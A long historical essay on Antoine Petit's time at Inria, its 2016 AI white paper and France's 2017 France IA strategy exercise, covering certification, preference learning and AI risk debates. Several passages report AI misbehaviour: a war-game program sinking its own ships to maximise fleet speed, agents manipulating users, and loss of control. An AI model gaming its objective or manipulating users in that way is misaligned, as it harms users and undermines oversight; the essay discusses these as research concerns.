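# Antoine Petit at Inria and France's early AI strategy, 2014–2018

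## Antoine Petit and Inria before the AI strategies, 2014–2016

Antoine Petit (born 1960) is a French computer scientist and research manager. He ran Inria, France's public research institute for computer science and applied mathematics, from autumn 2014 until January 2018, then became head of the CNRS, the national centre for scientific research, which covers nearly all disciplines. He led Inria for most of the run-up to France's first national strategy for artificial intelligence. The institute published a white paper on AI in 2016, and early in 2017 it took part in France IA, a government exercise that drew up proposals for a strategy. In March 2018, two months after Petit left, the mathematician and member of parliament Cédric Villani delivered the report that preceded the strategy.

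Petit had worked on proving that software behaves correctly, not on AI, and by 2014 he had spent more than a decade managing other people's research.

### Petit's career to 2014

In *Notice détaillée et travaux*, a long curriculum vitae he compiled while still Inria's deputy chief executive, Petit (2014) splits his career at 2002. He calls the first half "classic". He wrote a thesis on formal languages in 1985 and taught at Orléans and Paris-Sud. In 1994 he became a professor at the École normale supérieure de Cachan, a selective public college near Paris, where he headed the computer science department from 1995 to 2001.

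His field was verification, which uses mathematics to establish whether a program or a machine does what its designers specified. Most of his later papers concern real-time systems, in which the timing of events matters as well as their order. A run of such a system is a sequence of pairs (a, d), where a is an action and d is the time at which it occurs. Petit described the acceptable runs with timed automata, a model that Rajeev Alur and David Dill introduced in 1990. A timed automaton is a finite set of states with transitions between them, plus some clocks that all advance at the same rate. A transition can carry a condition on the clocks and can reset a clock to zero.

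A timed automaton can model a level crossing whose barrier must start to fall within ten seconds of a train's approach. It resets a clock x at the action "approach" and allows the action "lower" only while x ≤ 10. It therefore accepts the run (approach, 3), (lower, 9) and rejects the run (approach, 3), (lower, 15). Petit and his co-authors studied the effects of altering this model, for instance by letting some transitions happen unobserved or setting clocks to values other than zero. They also worked on constructing controllers for timed systems, which is harder than checking an existing system.

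This work led to five books and about fifty refereed publications, and had largely stopped by 2004. After that, Petit writes, he was an active researcher only during the first half of 2006.

His second career began in November 2001, when he became a deputy director in the research ministry's research directorate, responsible for mathematics and information technology. The post took 80% of his time, and he had a staff of three or four scientists. He oversaw the ministry's scientific dealings with Inria and two CNRS departments. In 2003 he also helped set up three funding programmes. One, on new interfaces of mathematics, had €1 million. The other two, one on very large data sets and one on computer security, had €5.5 million each, and Inria and the CNRS paid for temporary research posts in both.

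In 2004 he moved to the CNRS as scientific director of its department for information and communication sciences, which had about 110 laboratories and nearly 11,500 people. He persuaded the CNRS management to give the department more staff rather than more money, because its laboratories were shorter of people than of funds. He and his advisers also chose four deliberately broad scientific priorities: information technology and the life sciences, very large data sets, embedded systems, and nanotechnology. AI was not a separate priority, which was unremarkable in 2004, as the term became prominent over the next twelve years.

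Petit later became the CNRS's regional director for the south-west. The job ended abruptly in January 2006, after the CNRS's director general, Bernard Larrouturou, left. Petit calls the departure a "resignation", in his own quotation marks. He returned to Cachan for six months and joined Inria in the summer of 2006.

Petit ran Inria's Paris-Rocquencourt research centre for four years and became deputy chief executive in 2010. As deputy, he coordinated relations with the ministries and partnerships with companies, local authorities and other research bodies, according to *Antoine Petit New Chairman and CEO of Inria*, a notice in ERCIM News. He was also acting director of technology transfer for part of 2013. His five-year appointment as chairman and chief executive, succeeding Michel Cosnard, dates from 26 September 2014, but CNRS (2022) and most other accounts count his term from October.

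### What Inria is

The French state founded the institute in 1967 as part of the Plan Calcul, a programme to build up a national computer industry. The ministries for research and industry both supervise it, which reflects its dual mission of doing first-rate research and getting the results into use. *Audit de l'Institut national de recherche en informatique et en automatique (INRIA)* (Lartail, Kallenbach and colleagues, 2018) gives the fullest outside description of Inria under Petit. For this audit, five government inspectors examined Inria's work with companies, mainly from 2012 to 2016. They reported 2,400 staff, an annual budget of €231 million, eight research centres across France and close to 4,500 publications a year.

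*Artificial Intelligence*, Inria's 2016 white paper, briefly describes the project-team, the institute's basic unit. A project-team gathers researchers, university lecturers, doctoral students and engineers around one leading scientist and one scientific or technological problem. It lasts eight years on average and twelve at most. Inria had more than 160 such teams in 2016, and Lartail and colleagues counted 183 two years later. Because every team expires, management can shift effort towards a new priority such as AI by choosing which teams to create, without closing any early.

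Inria differs from the universities and the CNRS, which also employ computer scientists, in its narrow field and its obligation to companies. Lartail and colleagues recall that transferring research results to companies that could use them was the original justification for creating an independent institute rather than a department of the CNRS. In practice, the three are hard to separate. Many project-teams combine Inria employees with CNRS or university staff, and in Nancy all three kinds of institution share a single laboratory, LORIA.

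Institutions that share a team compete for credit for its contracts with companies, because any of the members' employers may sign them. The inspectors called this paradoxical. They also found that the managements of Inria and the CNRS had not met in a joint committee on the use of research results since 2015. No single institution was therefore in charge of France's public AI research, though Inria would later offer to speak for the field.

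### The plan Petit inherited

Inria works to multi-year strategic plans. The plan in force when Petit took over, "Towards Inria 2020", covered 2013 to 2017. The board had adopted it in December 2012, when he was already deputy chief executive.

The extract that Inria's staff later reprinted in the white paper shows a plan in two halves. One half concerns what digital science can do for people, under the headings of health and well-being, human environments "from the individual to society", and knowledge and education. The other half sets priorities within the discipline:

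- computing the future, which covers models, software and digital systems;
- mastering complexity, which covers data, networks and flows;
- interacting with the real and digital worlds, which covers interaction, uses and learning.

None of these headings names artificial intelligence. The closest terms are "learning", at the end of the third priority, and "data", in the second. Inria already did a good deal of AI research, but the plan sorted research by purpose and broad problem, so teams in machine learning, computer vision, speech, robotics and knowledge representation could fit under different headings. By 2016 the leaders of the project-teams had drawn up a common list of keywords for their work, with AI at the top level. Around 2016 Inria also began to present these scattered teams as one subject.

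The plan was slightly more explicit about companies, but Lartail and colleagues found its two pages on transfer unclear. The main instruments were joint laboratories with large industrial groups, each based on a shared research programme, and "Innovation Labs", which pair one project-team with one small or medium-sized firm. Of the plan's other schemes, a national consortium for bringing digital research to market lost its state backing, a scheme for small software publishers passed to another organisation, and "Open Inria", which was to offer mature technologies to a wide public, never started.

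Petit himself gave technology transfer a higher priority in Inria's strategy. From his arrival, Inria's management summed up its policy as scientific excellence "at the service of technology transfer and of society", a phrase he repeated to members of parliament in 2018. Inria created a post of deputy director general for transfer and industrial partnerships. Its 2015–2019 performance contract with the state set targets of ten new start-ups a year, up from an average of about five, and five new Innovation Labs a year, up from two. The contract also called for 40% growth in income from research contracts with companies.

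Companies paid Inria directly for only €5.7 million of research in 2016, or 2.47% of its budget, even after growth of 15% over four years. In any given year, a tenth of the teams earned between 50% and 60% of this money. Lartail and colleagues blamed incentives above all, because Inria promoted researchers mainly on scientific excellence, and working with a company can slow their publications. They also saw a gap, even at board level, between what Inria said about transfer and what it achieved. Their criticism should be read with some caution, since the inspectors were asked to look only at transfer and complained that management kept its distance from the audit. But their figures are hard to dispute, and they suggest that Petit's formula described an ambition more than what Inria was actually doing.

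### Industrial partners and the pull of foreign firms

About twenty companies, French and foreign, had lasting relations with Inria and had signed many contracts with it over five years. Most others came once for a particular need. The strategic plan gave priority to large groups that already had research and development in France or were likely to build it up. Nationality was not part of this criterion, so a foreign company that did research in France qualified.

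Inria's oldest well-known foreign partnership was a joint research centre with Microsoft in the Paris region, which predated Petit's term by several years. Facebook came next. It had put the French computer scientist Yann LeCun in charge of its AI research in January 2014, and early in 2015 it bought Wit.ai, a start-up with French founders whose free online platform lets developers add a voice assistant to their applications, as the French magazine Technologie (2016) reported. When Facebook opened an AI laboratory in Paris that year, Inria signed a collaboration agreement with it. An Inria news list records the agreement and, a little later, Facebook's gift of graphics processors, the chips researchers use to train neural networks.

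Petit himself is the source for the rest of the list. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. Antoine Petit* (2018), the minutes of the hearing on his nomination to the CNRS, he named Fujitsu, Samsung and Facebook as new strategic partners from abroad, and the telecoms operator Orange and the aerospace manufacturer Safran as French ones. He gave no dates, so some of these agreements may be later than mid-2016. Microsoft is probably missing from the list only because its centre was not new. The performance contract had put more weight on small firms than on large groups, but Petit cited large companies to show what Inria's science could attract.

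A research institute can easily welcome a partner like Facebook, which brings equipment and hard problems and employs people who read the same papers. Lartail and colleagues saw this shared reading as a strength, because the heads of industrial research centres follow what Inria's scientists publish, and good publications lead to contracts. Such partnerships were harder for a government to judge, for three reasons that reinforced one another.

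The state had created Inria to promote technological independence, but by the 2010s American companies dominated the digital economy. Domestic demand was also weak. The inspectors observed that French companies could not always absorb research as advanced as Inria's, and that large groups increasingly let start-ups innovate and then bought them. Public money could therefore fund research that led to products and profits elsewhere. Inria also faced competition for researchers. Its white paper notes that many AI scientists had gone on to lead corporate research laboratories, and names Google, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft among the firms investing in the field. Inria planned to hire 28 researchers in 2016, across all its subjects. At that rate, if a single foreign laboratory in Paris recruited even a handful of senior people a year from one specialism, Inria might not be able to replace them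 fast enough.

It is unclear how many researchers Inria lost in this way, because the inspectors found that it kept poor records of staff who left for industry. They also regarded such departures as a form of transfer that Inria undervalued, since researchers who join a company take their knowledge with them. On that view, a move to Facebook's Paris laboratory was better for France than a move to California, and an agreement between Inria and the laboratory was a way to let researchers keep moving in both directions. Whether such a move counts as a loss depends largely on whether one thinks the benefit follows the researcher or goes to the laboratory's owner.

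### What Petit said in these years

Very little of what Petit said about AI between his appointment and mid-2016 is easy to trace. He may well have discussed it, since the head of a national computer science institute gives many speeches, but no well-known interview or address from those months sets out his position. The surviving documents are mostly institutional. They show what Inria was doing and how it wanted to appear, but they are weak evidence of what Petit himself thought.

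The closest Petit came to a statement of his own was a passage about software in general in the 2014 curriculum vitae. He argued that critical software, whose failure can cause deaths or large financial losses, was no longer confined to transport, telecommunications and energy. Software had also become the weak link in electronic commerce, leisure and health, he wrote, so the scientific and economic stakes of verification had never been so high. He was making a specialist's case for verification, a specialised field, and was writing about programs that people design line by line and whose intended behaviour can be specified in advance.

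## Inria's 2016 white paper on artificial intelligence

In September 2016 Inria published *Artificial Intelligence: Current challenges and Inria's engagement*, the first in a series of white papers on major topics in digital science. The paper, released in English and French, covers the main open problems in AI research, Inria's work on them, and the public debate about AI's dangers. One of the open problems, establishing that an AI system behaves as intended, is close to Petit's old field of verification, but there is no sign that he wrote any of the text.

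### Who wrote it, and what for

Bertrand Braunschweig, director of Inria's research centre at Saclay, coordinated the white paper. Inria credits 45 contributors, most of them heads or members of project-teams. Petit is not among them, but Nozha Boujemaa, his adviser on big data, is. The English edition has no foreword, and no launch statement by Petit is easy to find in either language. As chief executive he presumably approved publication, so the document shows what he was willing to let Inria say publicly.

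Most of the white paper consists of short accounts of Inria project-teams, grouped by subject, and the organisers of a 2018 Inria workshop called it Braunschweig's "cataloging work". The subjects with the most Inria teams and researchers come first, starting with machine learning, followed by vision and speech, knowledge representation, robotics, neuroscience, and language processing. The white paper contains no budget or demands of the government, but the technology writer Olivier Ezratty supposed, in *Les hauts et les bas du plan France intelligence artificielle*, that it inspired the research group of France IA a few months later.

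The catalogue also puts Inria's AI publications from 2005 to 2015 at 431 journal papers and 959 conference papers. Both figures are lower bounds, because Inria's database did not index some papers properly before 2012. The accompanying text gives a figure of more than 1,000 conference papers, presumably to allow for the missing ones.

These numbers are good evidence that Inria worked on many kinds of AI well before the subject became fashionable. Two robotics conferences account for 219 of the conference papers, or 23%. The two leading machine-learning conferences, NIPS and ICML, account for 119. Among journals, the *International Journal of Computer Vision* published the most papers, 68.

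The tables contain no citation counts, yearly figures or outside totals, so they cannot be used to judge the papers' quality, whether output was rising, or how Inria compared with other institutes. Some entries also look incomplete. Inria lists only three papers in eleven years in *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence*, another leading computer vision journal, which seems far too few. Schoenauer and Lefèvre (2022) still gave the round numbers 400 and 1,000 in *AI@INRIA*, but for the years 2006 to 2016.

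### The research challenges

The white paper attributes the recent excitement about AI mainly to deep learning, in which neural networks with many layers learn from very large amounts of data. It cites examples including the University of Toronto's victory in the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest and Google DeepMind's defeat of the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It then names five generic challenges, which mostly concern going from such achievements to systems that people could rely on every day.

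Inria calls the first challenge "situated AI", meaning that a system must take in data from sensors, work out its context, act on the real world and keep functioning as conditions change. A system must also keep humans in the loop by explaining its decisions and adapting to different users, or they will not trust it. AI researchers need to be open to other disciplines, since an AI is usually one part of a larger system and its effects concern economists and lawyers as well as engineers. Multitasking is a challenge because most AI systems did one thing well, while a robot has to remember facts, learn concepts, move about and deal with people all at once. The last challenge is validation and certification, which an AI should have before anyone puts it in charge of an aircraft or a hospital ward.

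The challenges specific to machine learning are more technical. Most of the successes used supervised learning, in which people label every training example with the right answer. Companies paid workers to label data through services such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, but most data has no labels, so Inria wanted better ways to learn without them. It also wanted systems that could keep learning while in use and revise what they had learned. Some teams worked on learning under constraints such as privacy and limited energy. MAGNET, a team in Lille, wanted many separate systems to learn from data that stays where it is, instead of collecting it all in one place.

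Another problem was how to combine learning with reasoning. A neural network represents a word or an image as a list of numbers, which works well for approximating complicated functions, while logical rules work on symbols. Nearly all the recent progress had been in numerical methods, and the contributors complained that it left out reasoning.

TAO, a team at Saclay, also warned against mistaking correlation for causation. Children with more books at home get better marks, but sending books to every household would not raise marks if everything else stayed the same. A model that has learned only the correlation is therefore a poor basis for decisions. TAO feared that "irrational exuberance" about big data would end in disappointment and a loss of support for research, as had happened to AI before, but no such collapse followed.

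The white paper's assessment of transfer learning also soon became outdated. Transfer learning uses what a system has learned on one task to help with another that has less data. In 2016 the contributors called its results modest, because there was no general method for deciding what to carry over. By the time of the second edition, Braunschweig (2021) could report in *Inteligencia Artificial* that language models trained first on unlabelled text needed very few labelled examples to learn a specific task. In speech recognition, the same approach had cut the labelled audio required from 1,000 hours to ten.

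### Why a learning system is hard to certify

The contributors thought that certifying ordinary software was already difficult and that extending certification to complex AI systems would be "an overwhelming undertaking". The level crossing used to illustrate Petit's timed automata shows why certification is so difficult.

Suppose a sensor on the track detects the train. A verification program can then check every possible run of the automaton by grouping the infinitely many clock readings into a finite number of cases. It either proves that the barrier always meets the ten-second requirement or produces a run in which the barrier does not.

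If the sensor is replaced with a camera and a neural network that decides whether a train is coming, the network must report a train whenever the image shows one approaching. But nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show an approaching train. If engineers could, they would have little need for a network that learns. The labelled training images only give examples of the requirement, so the verification program has no exact definition to check the network against. Sebag, Akrour and Schoenauer (2015), in *Learning with the human in the loop*, list this lack of an explicit specification as a reason for interactive learning, along with users' vague goals and a changing world.

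Engineers can still test the network, but testing proves much less. A network that misjudges each image with probability p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing n independent tests without an error. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below p, engineers need that chance to be at most 0.05, which takes about 3/p faultless tests. Showing that the network errs less than once in a thousand images therefore takes about 3,000 faultless tests, and less than once in a million takes about three million. The contributors noted that 99.9% precision is too low for critical work on millions of images, since it leaves 1,000 errors in every million.

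Even three million faultless tests cover only images like the ones tested. Snow or a dirty lens may produce different images. If the network continues to learn after the test, the program in use is no longer the one the engineers certified. The adaptability that Inria wanted from AI systems therefore makes them harder to certify.

Braunschweig added two difficulties in the second edition. Slight changes to an input can make a deep-learning model give a wrong answer, and there was no general defence. Certification also needs agreed standards, which the International Organization for Standardization and others had only begun to write. The government had already made securing and certifying AI one of two AI topics in its programme of "Grands défis", or grand challenges, in July 2018 (Inria, 2019).

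### Programming by feedback

The white paper opens with a story about a household robot that reads its owner the news, including an item on the Miss France contest. The owner asks not to hear about such things again, and the robot remembers. TAO, a team led jointly by Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag, was working on a more systematic version of this, which it called programming by feedback. The team intended it for tasks whose users cannot say in advance exactly what they want.

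The idea grew out of work on swarms of robots. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, pointed out that an expert can hardly write a formula to score a swarm's behaviour, or demonstrate the right behaviour, but can often still watch several attempts and rank them. Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, reduced the user's task to comparing two solutions at a time. Their computer repeats four steps:

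1. It shows the user a pair of solutions.
2. The user chooses the better one.
3. It updates its estimate of the user's utility function, a formula that scores solutions by how much the user would like them.
4. It searches for the next solution to show.

Suppose a robot is learning to carry coffee, and each attempt gets a mark out of ten for speed and another for smoothness. The robot models the user's utility as (1 − w) × speed + w × smoothness, where w is an unknown number between 0 and 1. Attempt A scores 8 for speed and 3 for smoothness, and attempt B scores 5 and 7. The utility of A is therefore 8 − 5w, and that of B is 5 + 2w. If the user prefers B, then 5 + 2w > 8 − 5w, so w must be above 3/7, or about 0.43.

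The robot next picks a pair that will divide the remaining range. Attempt C scores 7 and 5, and attempt D scores 3 and 7, so their utilities are 7 − 2w and 3 + 4w. If the user prefers C, w must be below 2/3. The two answers then place w between 0.43 and 0.67, without the user having to put a number on the value of smoothness.

People also make mistakes, and one careless answer could permanently rule out the true value of w. Akrour and colleagues therefore had the computer allow for the user's limited competence, so that an answer makes some values less likely without excluding them.

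This was a good bet, as learning from people's comparisons later became a standard way to train chatbots, called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Researchers still use it on robots too. In *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning* (2025), participants described how a four-legged robot should move and then ranked four attempts. This combination worked better than either descriptions or rankings alone. Asking for further verbal corrections often failed to improve the robot's gait and could be more of a burden than ranking.

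Researchers have not settled how best to use the rankings. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) distinguishes methods that estimate the user's utility function from methods that search directly for behaviour the user will rank highly, and notes that earlier researchers had used the two separately. Riad Akrour, the first author of TAO's papers, joined Inria's Lille centre in 2022 and was still working on the subject in 2024 (Akrour, 2024, *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback*).

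### The debates about AI

The white paper's chapter on debates begins with the technological singularity. According to this hypothesis, a machine that could improve its own design would set off a runaway process, ending in an intelligence that humans could neither understand nor control. The white paper presents the idea without endorsing it, mostly in a long quotation from Wikipedia. A large-type extract in the margin could mislead a hasty reader, because it states that superintelligent machines will dominate mankind but omits the words that attribute the claim to singularity theory. The white paper adds that the theory's advocates are close to transhumanism, the movement to enhance human abilities with technology, and that some people see the singularity as desirable and others as dangerous.

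The chapter then discusses autonomous weapons. An open letter published at an AI conference in 2015 called for a ban on weapons that operate beyond human control. Thousands of people signed it, including Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and some of the white paper's own contributors. The chapter also covers the risk that high-speed trading software will crash markets, as in the Flash Crash of 2010, and the risk that data mining will expose private facts by linking people's records. It mentions unemployment caused by automation in half a sentence.

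The contributors also warn that developers have a financial reason to build abilities such as optimisation and data mining, but much less reason to build in respect or ethics. If optimisation and performance were a system's only goals, they write, the result could be a "recipe for large scale disasters", in which "tireless and shameless artificial agents" manipulate and abuse their users. A capable system with too narrow a goal and a great many users would pose this danger even if it were not superintelligent.

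For an overall judgement, the chapter relies on *Rise of Concerns About AI*, a short article that the American computer scientists Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz published in 2015. They asked their colleagues to concentrate on five risks:

- bugs, including the failure of a learned system in a situation it has not met before;
- cyberattacks, for instance by someone who tampers with the training data;
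- the "Sorcerer's Apprentice", a system that carries out an instruction literally, such as a car that drives at 125 mph because its passenger asked to reach the airport as quickly as possible;
- shared autonomy, where control passes between a person and a machine, as when pilots take over from an autopilot without fully understanding the situation;
- socioeconomic impacts, especially on jobs and the distribution of wealth.

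According to the white paper, Dietterich and Horvitz thought loss of control deserved "moderate attention" because it was not critical in the foreseeable future. This paraphrase is weaker than what they wrote. Dietterich and Horvitz put the nearer risks first, but they also wrote that computer scientists "must continue to investigate" loss of control even if they judge the risk to be very small and distant. They called for deeper study of how superintelligence, or anything else, might lead to even a temporary loss of control.

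They also thought the near and distant risks were connected, since many stories about runaway superintelligence are versions of the Sorcerer's Apprentice. The white paper leaves out this connection, although it would have strengthened the case for some of Inria's research, such as programming by feedback, which is an attempt to find out what a person wants without relying on a literal instruction.

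### CERNA and COERLE

Inria responded to the debates mainly through institutions. It had helped to create CERNA, a think tank on research ethics in digital science, within Allistene, an alliance of French research organisations in the field. CERNA makes general recommendations to researchers, and its first report was on robotics. Inria had also set up COERLE, a committee of its own scientists and outside members that assesses the legal and ethical risks of individual research projects and decides whether they need supervision.

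The two bodies were a reasonable arrangement for a research institute. For example, a team that planned to film elderly people at home could take general guidance from CERNA and have COERLE examine the project. But both bodies dealt with how research was conducted, while most of the dangers in the white paper come from how AI is used. Neither had authority over a bank's trading software, an army's weapons or a company's products. Inria could inform the public and the government about these dangers, which it described as part of its mission, and it encouraged its researchers to speak to the press.

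### The second edition and later events

Braunschweig's second edition appeared in 2021, three years after Petit left Inria. It is version 2 of record hal-01564589 in HAL, France's open research archive. It is about twice as long as the first edition, and its introduction describes AI's challenges as key to France's "digital sovereignty", a phrase missing from the 2016 introduction.

The second edition's debates chapter keeps the singularity, the weapons letter and the paragraph on Dietterich and Horvitz. Braunschweig added seven themes: trust, data governance, employment, human oversight, bias, privacy and security, and sustainability. The clearest change is on bias, which the first edition barely mentioned. The second explains that algorithms absorb their designers' assumptions and those in the data, and adds that there were dozens of reports on fairness but practically no solutions. By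 then, CERNA had published a second report, on good practice in machine learning, and Inria had helped create a national committee on digital ethics.

The second edition also covers the practical question of how people can take back decisions they have delegated to a machine when circumstances change. But it still gives loss of control a low priority. That judgement came with no date, so later events cannot strictly refute it, but it has aged badly as advice on where to direct research. By 2026 AI agents were completing long tasks with little supervision, and governments and AI companies were treating loss of control as a serious policy problem. "Moderate attention" now looks like too little, although this does not show that a catastrophic loss of control is likely. The original article's call for continued study has held up better than Inria's summary of it.

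Both editions also state that giving AI norms and values is far beyond current science. Their example is a robot on its way to buy milk that must decide whether to stop and help someone whose life is in danger. Even in 2016 this was in some tension with TAO's work, because Sebag, Akrour and Schoenauer (2013), in *Robotic modelling of the teacher's values and mistakes*, had already used the word "values" for what their robots learned from a human teacher. Those values were one person's preferences about a task, however, whereas the white paper was about moral norms. A robot that has learned how someone likes coffee served has learned nothing about helping strangers in danger, unless the teacher's comparisons included such a case.

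By 2026 the claim was out of date in one respect. Developers routinely trained general-purpose models on human comparisons and written principles, and an ordinary chatbot could explain why the robot should stop. But nobody had a reliable method for ensuring that a system would act on such principles in situations unlike those in its training.

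## The France IA exercise, January to March 2017

The government launched France IA four months after the white paper appeared. The exercise lasted two months and involved several of Inria's best-known researchers. Petit appeared beside two ministers on the final day. But Braunschweig gave the clearest statement of what Inria wanted from a strategy when he addressed members of parliament the day before France IA began.

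### Inria asks for a billion euros

OPECST, the parliamentary office that assesses scientific and technological choices, had asked the deputy Claude de Ganay and the senator Dominique Gillot to report on AI. On 19 January 2017 they held a day of public hearings at the Senate. De Ganay introduced Braunschweig as the representative of Petit, who could not come. The transcript, printed as an annex to their report, *Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée* (de Ganay and Gillot, 2017), therefore gives Inria's position but not Petit's own words.

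Braunschweig mostly summarised the white paper, but he also reported that about a third of Inria's 200 or so project-teams now worked on AI in some way, a share that had grown markedly with the rise of machine learning. Inria was preparing its strategic plan for 2018 to 2022, and he promised that several of the plan's main challenges would concern AI, which had no heading of its own in the previous plan. He was especially keen on joining machine learning to the models that scientists build of physical and other systems. Learning algorithms mostly ignored these models and worked from raw data, and he called a two-way link between the algorithms and the models something of a "Grail".

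He also repeated the white paper's point that it is hard to certify a system that learns. The next speaker, David Sadek, research director of the Institut Mines-Télécom, a group of engineering schools, described a war game that the US Department of Defense had once used to train naval officers, in which the program kept winning. Its designers had told it to maximise the speed of its fleet, so it sank its own damaged ships, which would have slowed the others down. Dietterich and Horvitz called this kind of literal obedience the Sorcerer's Apprentice. Sadek wanted developers to prove what a system would do before anyone used it.

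But Braunschweig thought the greatest challenge was strategic. Foreign companies were tempting French researchers with high salaries and generous funding, while French companies needed the technology that those researchers understood. The main purpose of a national plan could be to connect the two groups. Inria thought France should mobilise at least €1 billion over ten years, including public money and contributions from companies and local authorities. That is €100 million a year from all sources, less than half of Inria's annual budget, which was a fairly modest request for a technology that Inria wanted the country to prioritise.

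Others at the hearing were more concerned with who would spend the money than with the amount. Laurence Devillers, a computer scientist at the Sorbonne and a CNRS laboratory, said that the CNRS, Inria and the Institut Mines-Télécom had all described much the same challenges. She asked the speakers to forget their institutions for a while, saying France had too many separate "chapels".

### How the exercise ran

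Axelle Lemaire, secretary of state for digital affairs and innovation, and Thierry Mandon, her counterpart for higher education and research, launched France IA on 20 January at Agoranov, a Paris start-up incubator. *La stratégie IA en France* (2017), a press kit from the Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur et de la Recherche, gives the timetable. Seventeen working groups had until 14 March to propose policies, and had to submit a first note on priorities after a month. Meanwhile, the organisers interviewed start-ups and heard from nine international companies. They also held three days of public events around the country, where more than 2,000 people produced 56 recommendations.

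Most of the published work comes from ten groups, which covered research, training, technology transfer, start-ups and their environment, autonomous vehicles, customer relations, finance, sovereignty and security, economic and social effects, and a map of French AI. The organisers tended to mix officials with outsiders, and France Stratégie, the government's policy institute, summed up the method by saying that AI "needs to be collective intelligence". Rand Hindi, founder of the start-up Snips and a member of the government's digital advisory council, led the group on economic and social effects with Lionel Janin of France Stratégie (Hindi, Janin and colleagues, 2017, *Anticiper les impacts économiques et sociaux de l'intelligence artificielle*).

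Researchers had reason to take part. In its *Bulletin No 96* (2017), the French association for AI (AFIA) told readers that public and private organisations would set the research priorities themselves, and that funding would follow from PIA 3, the third round of the state's long-term investment programme.

Lemaire left the government in late February, while the groups were still at work. Christophe Sirugue, the secretary of state for industry, took over her responsibilities at short notice. The group leaders presented their proposals to France IA's orientation committee on 17 March, and President François Hollande received the report on 21 March at the Cité des sciences et de l'industrie, a Paris science museum. Hollande was not running in the presidential election, whose first round was a month away.

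### Who took part from Inria

The published programme for 21 March lists Petit only at the opening press conference, with Mandon, Sirugue, Villani, Hindi and Sadek. The ministry's press kit contains no statement by him, and no transcript of the press conference is easy to find, so what he said that day is unknown.

It is also unclear whether Petit helped to steer the exercise. The ministry identified Villani as a member of the orientation committee but gave Petit only his Inria title. The main evidence for a larger role is Ezratty's *Les hauts et les bas du plan France intelligence artificielle*, which names Villani, Petit and Hindi as the heads of the plan and mentions Petit alongside Villani when discussing the steering committee. Ezratty was well informed but was not an eyewitness, as he had turned down an invitation to contribute because he was not free on the dates.

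Other people from Inria did more. Braunschweig was one of three working-group leaders who presented the report just before Hollande received it. Francis Bach, a machine-learning researcher at Inria's Paris centre, gave one of two short talks meant to inspire the audience. Two more Inria researchers, Cordelia Schmid and Gilles Dowek, spoke in a round table on living with AI, although the programme gave their affiliations with other institutions instead. Bach and Schmid had also served on the research group, as had Marc Schoenauer, co-leader of the TAO team.

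### What the research group proposed

The group on upstream research, research done long before any product, said the most about institutes like Inria. Sébastien Konieczny of the CNRS led the group, which had 17 researchers and four officials. Its chapter comes first in *Rapport de synthèse France Intelligence Artificielle*, from the same ministry.

The group concluded that AI research, in France and elsewhere, had split into communities that had little to do with one another. It counted eleven fields, and France had researchers of the highest international standard in all of them, which was not true of every country. However, large French companies did little upstream AI research. Recent successes such as the Go program AlphaGo and the poker program Libratus combined techniques from several fields, so the group wanted to support each field and bring them together.

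It argued against concentrating on fashionable subjects. The principles of deep learning were 25 years old, but they became useful only after more than ten years, when there was enough computing power and data. A government that had funded only the subjects that looked promising in the 1990s might well have missed them. The next breakthrough could come from an equally neglected field.

The more immediate problem was that many colleagues, young and senior, were leaving for companies, often foreign ones. The group accepted that public institutions could not match private salaries. But it thought that working conditions also drove people away. A researcher with a new idea typically waited a year for money, and funders expected quick publications. Many laboratories also lacked graphics processors. The group made five proposals, with costs over ten years:

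| Proposal | Purpose | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| InitIA | Five-year grants for ambitious, risky projects by one researcher and a team | €550 million |
| IA+X | Projects that join AI to another discipline, or two fields of AI to each other | €300 million |
| Shared infrastructure | Computing power, data sets (especially in French), software and staff | €150 million |
| AI centre | Seminars, visiting researchers and meetings with companies; running costs only | €70 million |
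| Links with companies | Industry-funded chairs, better-targeted subsidies and easier part-time work in both sectors | No new money |

The largest figure, at least €550 million over ten years, was for grants to researchers. Each year, the group wanted 40 grants of at least €1 million for established researchers and 30 of at least €500,000 for younger ones, a total of at least €55 million. The application would be only a few pages long. In return, winners might have to apply for a European grant before the money ran out, because France submitted too few applications to the European Research Council.

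Together the proposals cost €1.07 billion, so research alone would have used slightly more than the billion that Braunschweig had suggested for the entire national effort, including private money. The two figures are closer than they look, because Inria's was a minimum and the group hoped that companies would help pay for the centre. Still, adding the needs of training, start-ups and industry would have produced a much larger total than Inria's.

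The proposal that cost nothing, which later proved important, included looser rules for tenured researchers who wanted to divide their time between a public laboratory and a company. This arrangement, called the double position, could in principle slow the loss of researchers without the need to match company salaries.

### Did the white paper inspire the group?

The group also listed 36 "disruptive" research topics under nine themes. Ezratty guessed that Inria's white paper had inspired the group's work, and at first sight the two look alike. Eight of the group's eleven fields correspond to headings under which the white paper grouped Inria's teams: machine learning, vision, knowledge representation, the web, language, robotics, constraint solving, and the modelling of the mind and brain. The white paper had no headings for the other three, which are decision-making under uncertainty, planning,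 and systems of several interacting agents.

This is weak evidence, because almost any survey of AI would use similar headings. The white paper's five generic challenges are a better test because Inria chose them itself. Four have fairly close counterparts in the group's work. Situated AI resembles the group's topic of integrated AI and robotics, and keeping humans in the loop resembles its theme of explainability. The group also had a programme for work with other disciplines, and its theme of general AI covers much of what Inria meant by multitasking.

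None of the 36 topics is devoted to the fifth challenge, validation and certification, which suggests that the group did not use the white paper as a model. Some of the topics the group added match its members' interests. For example, computational social choice, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, is the speciality of Jérôme Lang, a CNRS member of the group.

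The most likely explanation is that the white paper and the group drew on some of the same people. Schoenauer's team features prominently in the white paper, and his colleague Michèle Sebag sent the group a contribution from outside. The group's members very probably knew the white paper, but their list does not appear to be copied from it.

### The inventory and the announced measures

The mapping group counted about 5,300 researchers in more than 250 teams, with over 4,000 of them outside the Paris region. It also found more than 270 specialised start-ups and 18 master's programmes with just over 1,000 students. According to the ministry, the number of start-ups had grown by more than 30% a year since 2010.

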